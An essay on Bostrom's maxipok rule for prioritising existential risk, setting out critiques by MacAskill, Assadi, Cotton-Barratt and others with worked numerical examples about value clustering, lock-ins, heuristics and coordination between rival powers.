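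Research on perception points the other way. Perceived brightness grows roughly with the logarithm of physical brightness, loudness and weight behave similarly, and there is some indication that pleasure does too. But there could still be huge differences between kinds of experience. Holding a newborn twin in each arm may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even though holding one is vastly better than eating ice cream.

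MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years worth nothing to you. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so if you prefer the ten years, you don't think the best possible experience is much more than a thousand times better than your own best moments. But people may be unable to imagine what they are turning down. Evolution may also have kept human joy well below what other minds could feel, since events lasting a few minutes can end an animal's chances of reproducing but can't improve them nearly as much.

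MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic. A year earlier, MacAskill and Moorhouse were more confident that the best uses of resources greatly outperform most others, though they didn't require a thousandfold difference. They also doubted that Russell or Dostoevsky would really have died ten years early to repeat the experience.

Even if the claim is true, it is awkward for defenders of maxipok who care about freedom. A free and happy civilization that never produced valorium would belong in the bottom cluster with the permanent tyranny. Under maxipok, a tyranny that filled the universe with valorium would be preferable to a free society that didn't.

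### Dividing resources among groups

MacAskill and Assadi think the third argument does not establish Dichotomy, even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. People with different aims may share the universe. If those who put resources to the best use control 30 percent of it and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.3. They could also control any other share, and individuals can divide their own budgets in the same way.

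People can also influence the shares. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and if it survives, the best users would control 30 percent of all resources. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.003, but raising the best users' share by one percentage point adds 0.009, three times as much.

This objection is less clear if value has a low upper limit, because a modest share of the universe might be enough to get close to that limit. The objection still works if some groups use their share to produce suffering, particularly if there is no limit to how bad suffering can be.

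One reply to MacAskill and Assadi is that division among very many groups could support clustering. Suppose each group independently has a 30 percent chance of using its resources in the best way and otherwise produces nothing of value. With ten equal groups, the future's value will typically differ from 0.3 by about 0.15. With ten thousand, it will typically differ by less than 0.005. Almost every future in which humanity survives until the division would then be worth about 0.3, so preventing earlier extinction might be the main way to do good.

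The reply shows that division doesn't always spread futures out, but the reply depends on the groups being independent. They would all descend from one civilization and might share its mistakes. If better education before the division raised each group's chance from 30 to 33 percent, the whole cluster would move from 0.30 to 0.33, and under Dichotomy people can't move a cluster like that. Defenders would also have to count as OK a future that wasted 70 percent of its value.

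### Uncertainty about the clusters

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best uses of resources are. MacAskill and Assadi think this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to a theory on which every future is worth 0 or 1, and a 40 percent chance to a theory on which futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They should then give a 32 percent chance to a future worth between 0.1 and 0.9, since 80 percent of the even spread lies in that range. Modest gains and losses in the future's value are therefore quite possible.

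MacAskill and Assadi notice a problem with this argument. If the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true, the theories on which it is true could dominate the calculation even if they are less likely. Someone might think, for instance, that morality matters more if there are objective moral truths, and that such truths would make societies converge. They reply that people could know those truths and still ignore them.

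The other two arguments require comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and there is no agreed way to do so. One method assumes that the gap between a worthless future and the best possible one is the same on all theories. Another assumes that something ordinary, such as stubbing a toe, is equally bad on all of them. None of the methods MacAskill and Assadi consider implies that the best futures are better if value has a low ceiling. Some imply that they are better if valorium vastly outperforms everything else, but those methods also give enormous influence to even more extreme theories. Suppose the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest on one theory and a hundred thousand times better on another. It is hard to justify being a hundred times more confident in the first, so the second dominates. A still more extreme theory then dominates the second, and so on without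 end.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much depends on the comparison. They consider these two options:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

One way of comparing moral theories strongly favors the safety-focused option, another puts it only slightly ahead, and a third clearly favors the upside-focused option. Applying Maxipok still requires deciding whether Common-sense utopia belongs in the cluster of OK outcomes, and the moral theories disagree about that. If it does, the safety-focused option has a 95 percent chance of success, compared with 70 percent for the upside-focused option. If it doesn't, the safety-focused option has only a 5 percent chance.

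### How hard near-best futures are to reach

In their 2025 essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future near-best if it achieves at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly great if at least 50 percent. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They argue that without deliberate effort to reach the best outcomes, very few surviving civilizations would have even a mostly great future.

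They think a single mistake could waste most of the future's value, even in a rich society whose members get what they want. For example, people might treat digital minds as property, or give them the vote and lose control of society. They might also create too few people or too many, or give distant star systems to whoever arrives first. For many of these choices, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

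In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average value is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only about 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent of them is worth about 0.48.

This model has no upper cluster. About 92 percent of futures are worth less than 0.1, and fewer than one in a thousand are worth more than 0.5. If every future worth less than 0.1 counted as an existential catastrophe, defenders of maxipok would have to say that most surviving civilizations end in one. They would then have reason to work on many of the problems that concern MacAskill and Moorhouse, such as the treatment of digital minds. Modest losses would still be common, because making any one factor 5 percent worse lowers the value of the whole future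 by 5 percent, whatever the other factors are.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a response to the essays, objects that a product of positive numbers can never be negative, but a civilization could do more harm than good, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe. Making such a civilization more powerful would make things worse. Including these futures would spread the bottom cluster over a much wider range.

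Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary. If the future's value depends on many factors, people who fix a few will still get most of the rest wrong. Multiplying the future's value by ten might only raise it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible. In worlds where civilization would otherwise converge on the best outcome, preventing a disaster such as a permanent dictatorship gains almost all of the possible value. Shulman concluded that people can do the most good in those worlds.

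This comes close to saying that people should act as if Dichotomy were true. MacAskill largely accepted the point about convergence and said he and Moorhouse had made a similar argument. But he replied that the problem is much less serious with five factors than with a hundred. He added that people could make a large difference in a world that had everything right except one factor, or could improve all the factors together. He also denied that Shulman's argument works if near-best futures are easy to reach because value has a ceiling, since reaching 100 percent of a low ceiling may be worth less than reaching a small fraction of a much higher one.

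MacAskill's estimates don't settle whether futures cluster, because they are averages. He once thought that a surviving civilization would achieve less than 1 percent of the value it could, then moved closer to 10 percent, and in 2025 settled on 5 to 10 percent. An average of 8 percent could mean an 8 percent chance of the best future and a 92 percent chance of a worthless one, which fits Dichotomy. It could also mean that every surviving civilization achieves exactly 8 percent. The average shows how much room there is to improve the future, but not whether people can improve it a little at a time.

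MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a mostly great future is trade between groups with different values. Suppose most people want something like Common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. With bargains like this, many different starting points could lead to near-best futures.

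It works less well when both groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes, because each then achieves value roughly in proportion to its share of them. Groups could also extort each other by threatening to create what their rivals most hate, and carrying out even a few such threats might destroy much of the future's value.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse suggests two further ways to be optimistic. People might trust future societies to find out what is valuable, or they might be satisfied if their own part of the universe goes well and nothing repugnant happens elsewhere. He thinks the essays weaken such views without refuting them. He also warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one would be bleak, since it could be far better than today's world, with the joy and freedom that implies.

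### Weaker claims and what the defense needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, defended maxipok in 2013 without claiming that all futures fall into two clusters. In reply to Beckstead, he argued that the rule rests on practical features of the actual risks as well as on the size of the future. He said many of those risks have thresholds, and his most obvious example was Parfit's point about killing the last survivors. He also expected the long-term future to depend on a pass-fail test of whether people built a stable, self-improving AI with the right kind of goals before something permanently prevented it.

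Beckstead agreed that such thresholds might exist but thought other scenarios were possible, including a future shaped by many groups competing through markets or democracy, in which values and institutions might improve or worsen by degrees. Even a threshold in technology doesn't guarantee one in value. An AI that reliably carried out its instructions would have passed an important test, but the future would still depend on who gave the instructions and how they shared what it produced.

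Yudkowsky also argued that if at least one way to reduce existential risk is better than the alternatives, people can compare all their options by their effect on existential risk alone. This works only if the options' other lasting effects are small. Suppose survival is almost certain. One project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 11 in 100,000, and another lowers it by 10 in 100,000 but also makes surviving futures 0.01 percent better. The second project adds nearly twice as much expected value, but Yudkowsky's method would favor the first.

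Cotton-Barratt's weaker version of Dichotomy covers only harmful lock-ins. He suggests that most of these would leave less than 10 percent of the future's value. Suppose there are ten equally likely harmful lock-ins, nine of which destroy 95 percent of the future's value and one of which destroys half. The nine account for about 94 percent of the expected loss, so someone who worried only about them would miss very little of it.

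They might still miss some of the best opportunities. If people could prevent the less drastic lock-in twenty times as easily as any of the others, working on it would do about ten times as much good. Cotton-Barratt's claim also considers lock-ins one at a time, not trade-offs between them and extinction. In Strong World Government, governments already know that they face one of the exceptions, so knowing that most lock-ins are worse doesn't help them.

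The rule could also be reliable without clustering, if futures varied continuously but people had no predictable way to influence where in the range civilization ended up. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried, as Hutchinson does, that improvements to values and institutions may fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill replied that he considers lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. If Mogensen is right to worry, preventing extinction could be the better choice even though the future isn't all-or-nothing.

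How much defenders have to prove therefore depends on which claim they are making. They can answer the charge that maxipok ignores permanent tyranny without any claim about clusters, since that answer depends only on the definition of existential catastrophe. To show that reducing existential risk should come before every other way of improving the long-term future, they need something close to Dichotomy or good evidence that people can't predictably make smaller improvements last. Cotton-Barratt's claim would support a more modest position, that maxipok is usually a good guide when people don't know which kind of lock-in they face.

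## Maxipok as a rule of thumb

A defender of maxipok can accept every counterexample so far and still recommend it as a rule of thumb. Drivers are right to keep two seconds behind the car in front, even though we can imagine an emergency in which this would cause a crash. The defender can say that maxipok is the same kind of advice, so giving the wrong answer in a few cases doesn't refute it.

Immediately after stating maxipok, Bostrom writes that it is "at best" a rule of thumb or "a prima facie suggestion," meaning one that holds unless a stronger reason overrides it. He thinks it is useful for setting priorities because altruism is too scarce for people to "fritter it away" on projects that feel good but achieve little.

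The disclaimer doesn't cover all the counterexamples. Bostrom justifies it by saying that there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. This helps with the thousand-year tyranny, which a defender of maxipok can oppose on grounds of rights, but not with Strong World Government, where the objection is that maxipok reduces the long-term value it was meant to increase.

Bostrom has also made stronger claims. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his 2003 paper, which calls minimizing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who are neutral about risk. His 2013 paper says that, given certain assumptions, making the right decision simplifies to following maxipok. But the same paper suggests it might be well worth accepting a temporary fall in welfare to make humanity's use of its resources "slightly more efficient" in the long term. Someone who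 believes this can't also think small permanent losses are negligible.

### The heuristic and "strong maxipok"

MacAskill and Assadi discuss what would follow if maxipok were false. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that this is "a type error," because a heuristic can't be true or false. He thinks people should ask how often it gives good answers, especially compared with other heuristics they might reasonably have adopted.

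He uses "strong maxipok" for the claim that the heuristic applies so widely that nearly all impartial consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, should adopt it as a guiding principle. That claim can be false, and he takes it to be MacAskill and Assadi's main target. He concedes that some of what Bostrom wrote supports strong maxipok and that others have relied on it. He had argued against it while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other heuristics might work better.

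Cotton-Barratt also complains that showing that better actions exist doesn't tell anyone how to find them. An investor in an index fund already knows that some shares will do better than the fund, but would need a way to pick them in advance before changing strategy. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt would want practical guidelines before he discarded maxipok. He welcomes the alternatives that MacAskill and Assadi suggest, but says the two don't directly argue that pursuing these alternatives would do more good in expectation than following maxipok.

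This is a fair criticism of their general advice, but a less fair one of the Strong World Government example. That example does suggest a guideline for governments, which is to check whether a safety measure causes a permanent loss and compare that loss with the risk the measure removes. They could follow it without a complete alternative to maxipok.

Defenders who call maxipok a heuristic still have to give reasons to trust it. People usually trust rules of thumb because they have seen them work, as when a doctor counts how many patients recovered after following one. Nobody can check maxipok this way, because its results would play out over billions of years. Bostrom points out that trial and error can't protect humanity from existential risks, since an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from it. For the same reason, it can't tell us much about how good maxipok is. Defenders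 have to argue from claims about the world instead, such as Cotton-Barratt's view that most harmful lock-ins would be drastic.

Counting how often a heuristic is right is also not enough. Suppose maxipok gives slightly better advice than a rival in 99 decisions, adding 0.0001 to the value of the future each time, but loses 0.04 in the hundredth by favoring the world government. It is right 99 percent of the time but loses about 0.03 overall. MacAskill and Assadi therefore have good reason to concentrate on the decisions with the highest stakes. But those decisions also best justify spending years on a full comparison, so the people making them need a shortcut less than someone deciding where to send a small donation.

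### When a simpler rule does better

A rule that ignores relevant information can do better than one that uses it, if the information is unreliable enough. Suppose a foundation is choosing between two projects. Project A adds 2 units of value by reducing existential risk, and project B adds 1. Either project might also change how good a surviving future would be. The foundation's estimate of this second effect is always wrong by 3 units. Each project's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the other's.

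If neither project really has a second effect, maxipok correctly favors A. A foundation that adds up all its estimates will choose B whenever it underestimates A and overestimates B, which happens a quarter of the time.

Now suppose B would also improve surviving futures by 2 units, so that it is worth 3 units to A's 2. Maxipok still favors A, so it is always wrong here, while the fuller calculation is still wrong only a quarter of the time. A mistake loses one unit in both kinds of choice. Maxipok therefore does better on average if fewer than a quarter of the foundation's choices are like this one.

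A foundation that knew how unreliable its estimates were could do at least as well as either method by giving those estimates less weight. Maxipok is the special case in which it gives them no weight. This is sensible if people can hardly ever predict modest, lasting effects, but wasteful if they can predict some of them fairly well.

The heuristic defense also assumes that people can estimate effects on existential risk more reliably than other effects. A reader of Forethought's summary of the paper doubts this and gives AI as an example. We could try to reduce the risk by stopping or slowing AI development, or by pressing ahead in the hope of learning to control AI before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. The reader argues that if we don't know which to choose, most other discussion is meaningless.

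That goes too far, because people can be unsure about AI and still know that better protection against pandemics would make humanity safer. Uncertainty about AI also affects maxipok's rivals, since applying them also requires counting the value of preventing a catastrophe. But the example does weaken the claim that existential risk is the easy part of the calculation. If a project might raise the risk as easily as lower it, a rule based only on that risk gives no more guidance than one based on every consideration.

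### What the broad definition costs

The broad definition stops people from using maxipok to justify a surveillance state that would probably become a permanent tyranny. This is a considerable advantage because people often apply heuristics without much thought. Someone who remembered only "maximize the chance of survival" might never ask what the survivors' lives would be like.

A drawback is that people must also judge which futures are drastically flawed. Bostrom thinks they can often do this without settling deep disputes. He compares existential risk to "democracy," another partly evaluative concept. Nobody needs a theory of politics to see that a jar of sterile pebbles isn't a democracy, though other cases are harder. He expects general agreement that it would be an existential catastrophe if a small population lived miserably forever in a ruined ecosystem, with powerful technology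 that it never used.

The extra judgment isn't always necessary. If a donor is comparing two vaccines that would affect only extinction risk, maxipok and the extinction-only rule require the same estimates. In the panopticon case, almost everyone can agree that a permanent reign of terror would be terrible, and the hard part is estimating how likely it is.

Even so, extinction is easier to recognize and agree on. This is another reason to discuss the different kinds of existential risk separately, as Cremer and Kemp propose. Preventing extinction or an unrecoverable collapse matters on many more moral theories than preventing stagnation or flawed realization. Someone who wouldn't mind if humanity never settled other planets may still care a great deal about preventing everyone's death. If advocates present both as the same kind of catastrophe, they may lose that person's support for work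 on extinction.

### Agreement between rival powers

A rule of thumb can also be useful because people with different aims can accept it. In the forum discussion of Forethought's summary, one commenter argues that maxipok is easier to coordinate around because it doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding. The commenter worries that moving away from maxipok brings people closer to "pivotal acts," drastic steps by which one group decides the future for everyone else.

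Some evidence suggests that rivals can agree on avoiding disaster. In January 2022, the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." This repeated a declaration that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made at Geneva in 1985 (Common Dreams, 2022). Britain and France had long resisted endorsing it because they thought it might weaken their nuclear deterrents. Gittings notes in *Comment on the January 2022 Joint Statement* that the five often struggle to agree, but all profess support for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

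In a paper on rivalry between major powers, Jones similarly concludes that working with mistrusted adversaries to avoid disasters is less attractive than broader cooperation, but more likely to produce lasting results.

However, it is much easier to make a declaration than a sacrifice. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after signing the 2022 statement. Petrovics (2026) argues that nuclear cooperation would serve the interests of the United States, Russia and China, but describes an arms race among them, including an American modernization program costing nearly $2 trillion. The arms race also pressures other countries to seek their own nuclear weapons.

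Bostrom's paper helps explain why a shared interest isn't enough. Reducing existential risk is a global public good, so everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. If a safety measure would cost one country $1 billion and be worth $5 billion to the world, but the country would receive only a tenth of that benefit, it would gain $500 million and so has reason to leave the work to others. Future generations would gain far more, but they can't pay anyone today.

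To the extent that the coordination argument succeeds, it mainly supports the extinction-only rule. The five governments agreed that a nuclear war would be a disaster for all of them, but not on what would count as a permanent tyranny. An agreement to prevent one might fail because each government saw another's political system as the tyranny.

The broad definition could make conflict more likely. Suppose a government believes there is a 20 percent chance that a rival will permanently impose its system on the world, and considers this an existential catastrophe. It estimates that a military confrontation would reduce that chance to 10 percent but carry a 5 percent risk of human extinction. On these estimates, the confrontation would raise the chance of an OK outcome from 80 percent to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent. The rival might make the same calculation about the government. Under the extinction-only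 rule, neither should start the confrontation, because it adds a risk of extinction.

Whether the government is making a mistake depends on how bad the rival's system would be. If a future under that system would be worthless, the confrontation also has the higher expected value. If that future would be worth 0.9, avoiding the confrontation has an expected value of 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.9) = 0.98, compared with about 0.94 for going ahead. People in a long conflict are likely to exaggerate how bad their enemy's victory would be, and under maxipok that exaggeration could justify risking everyone's life.

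Defenders of the broad definition can propose a more limited agreement under which nobody takes permanent control of the world. Governments with opposing values might accept this because each fears losing to the others. Such an agreement resembles Bostrom's proposal that humanity keep its options open. But a government that expected to win would have less reason to sign, and verifying that nobody was secretly preparing a takeover would be hard.

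A treaty doesn't have to state the moral rule its supporters follow. Someone who follows maxipok can support a treaty that mentions only extinction, provided it doesn't raise the risk of permanent tyranny more than it lowers the risk of extinction.

### Using existential risk to justify repression

Bostrom warns that people could use speculative fears to justify repression. He connects this danger to humanity's real need to act before an existential catastrophe happens and to get its precautions right the first time. But few institutions are rational enough to do this consistently, and less capable ones that try may easily make things worse.

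This matters more for a heuristic than for a theory of what is ultimately right, because anyone evaluating a heuristic has to consider what happens when careless or dishonest people use it. A security minister can describe an enormous danger that nobody can disprove, demand new powers and keep them after the evidence changes. The high stakes make the demand persuasive even if the minister assigns the danger a tiny probability.

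In a note, Bostrom suggests trying to keep people's total concern about risk roughly constant, so that as they worried more about existential risks, they would worry less about smaller ones, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand people. This might prevent public fear from growing indefinitely, but it wouldn't stop a government from moving its emergency powers from one threat to another.

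Under the broad definition, opponents of the security minister can reply in the minister's own terms that the new powers might lead to a permanent tyranny. But the definition also gives the minister another argument, because banning an opposition party is easier to defend as a way to stop that party from establishing a permanent tyranny than as protection against asteroids or pandemics. Legal limits on emergency powers could help with both problems, because they don't depend on anyone estimating existential risk correctly.

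### Comparing the rival rules

Bostrom compares maxipok with only one rival, the maximin principle, under which people choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can eliminate the possibility that a physical process that began in a distant galaxy will destroy Earth tomorrow, so, he says, maximin implies that everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Most people would reject that conclusion, so doing better than maximin isn't a very demanding test for maxipok.

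The more serious rivals differ in what they ask people to estimate. Suppose a donor is considering four projects:

- a system for detecting engineered pathogens
- legal and technical safeguards against someone using AI to take permanent control of the world
- a treaty to prevent a few countries from claiming most of the resources in space
- better civic education

Under the extinction-only rule, the donor estimates how much each project would improve civilization's chance of survival. The pathogen project will probably do well on that measure. The safeguards count only if a takeover would make extinction more likely, which is a serious omission. Maxipok also counts the chance that the safeguards would prevent a permanent tyranny, so the donor has to estimate how likely such a tyranny is and whether it would be bad enough to fall below the cut-off. The space treaty counts under maxipok only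 insofar as it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, even if it would make every surviving future 3 percent better.

The treaty could count as one of MacAskill and Assadi's "grand challenges", since their examples include space governance and the rights of digital beings. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and extinction is worth zero. Decisions about an event would reach their threshold of 0.1 percent of expected value if they could raise the chance of survival by 0.08 percentage points or make surviving futures 0.1 percent better.

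The donor can't use the threshold to divide money among the challenges that meet it. Suppose decisions about one challenge could change expected value by 5 percent, and the donor's money would achieve a hundred-thousandth of that. Decisions about another could change it by only 0.1 percent, but the money would achieve a hundredth of that. The donation would do twenty times as much good in the second case. Someone who chose the biggest challenge based on size alone would make the same mistake Beckstead found in the argument for prioritizing existential risk.

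A challenge can also meet the threshold even if no one knows which decision would be best. The donor might be confident that the rights of digital beings will matter enormously but not know whether to campaign for stronger rights or for more time to study the question.

MacAskill and Assadi end their paper with a shorter principle: "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur." Their suggestions include limits on computing power to slow AGI development, and institutions that prevent any one country or company from controlling AGI. To follow this principle, the donor has to estimate what is likely to become permanent and which version of it would be better.

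A donor following the principle would rightly avoid Strong World Government when the risk of extinction is 1 percent. But extinction is also a state that civilization is extremely unlikely to leave, so it counts as a lock-in. If the risk were 50 percent, the donor would have to choose between two bad lock-ins, and the principle doesn't specify how to compare them. Maxipok compares them by treating all existential catastrophes as equally bad and ignoring smaller losses. This comparison is often wrong, but people can apply it. To make the shorter principle equally definite, MacAskill and Assadi have to return to comparing expected values.

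Beckstead's focus on trajectory changes is the most inclusive of these rules, and the only one that clearly directs the donor's attention to civic education. The donor has to estimate how a better-educated population would affect civilization over an extremely long time. Beckstead recognized how speculative such estimates are, and gave the life of Jesus as an example of something whose lasting effects no one could have predicted. But he thought this difficulty was a reason to prefer broad improvements, because narrowly targeted plans often depend on many uncertain steps.

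Almost any worthwhile project can seem to improve the world's trajectory. The donor could fund a favorite school or museum and imagine that its influence would last for millions of years. Bostrom proposed maxipok partly to discourage this kind of giving.

| Rule | What people have to estimate | Where they are likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-only rule | The chance that civilization survives | Accepting a permanent tyranny that makes survival more likely |
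| Maxipok | The chance that the future will be above the cut-off | Ignoring lasting gains and losses that don't cross the cut-off |
| Grand challenges | How much decisions about an event could change expected value | Choosing large problems they can do little about |
| Avoiding or improving lock-ins | What will become permanent, and which version would be better | Having no way to weigh one bad lock-in against another |
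| Trajectory changes | The very long-term effects of present actions | Finding a reason to support almost any good cause |

Sometimes the donor can avoid choosing among the rules by funding work that serves both survival and the quality of the future. *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* (2024), a collection of short posts, argues that the best futures will come from having a good process of reflection guide civilization before a bad one takes over. Building a good process will require better tools for reasoning and coordination, which would also help people avoid extinction. Cotton-Barratt thinks projects of this kind have more leverage than those aimed mainly at quality, such as spreading good values or making the worst futures less likely.

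If he is right, a donor who follows maxipok will often support much the same work as one who follows MacAskill and Assadi. The two donors are more likely to disagree about permanent restrictions, where the same measure makes humanity safer and its future worse. Governments, rather than donors, will usually make those decisions, and the time a rule of thumb saves them matters very little compared with what they could lose.
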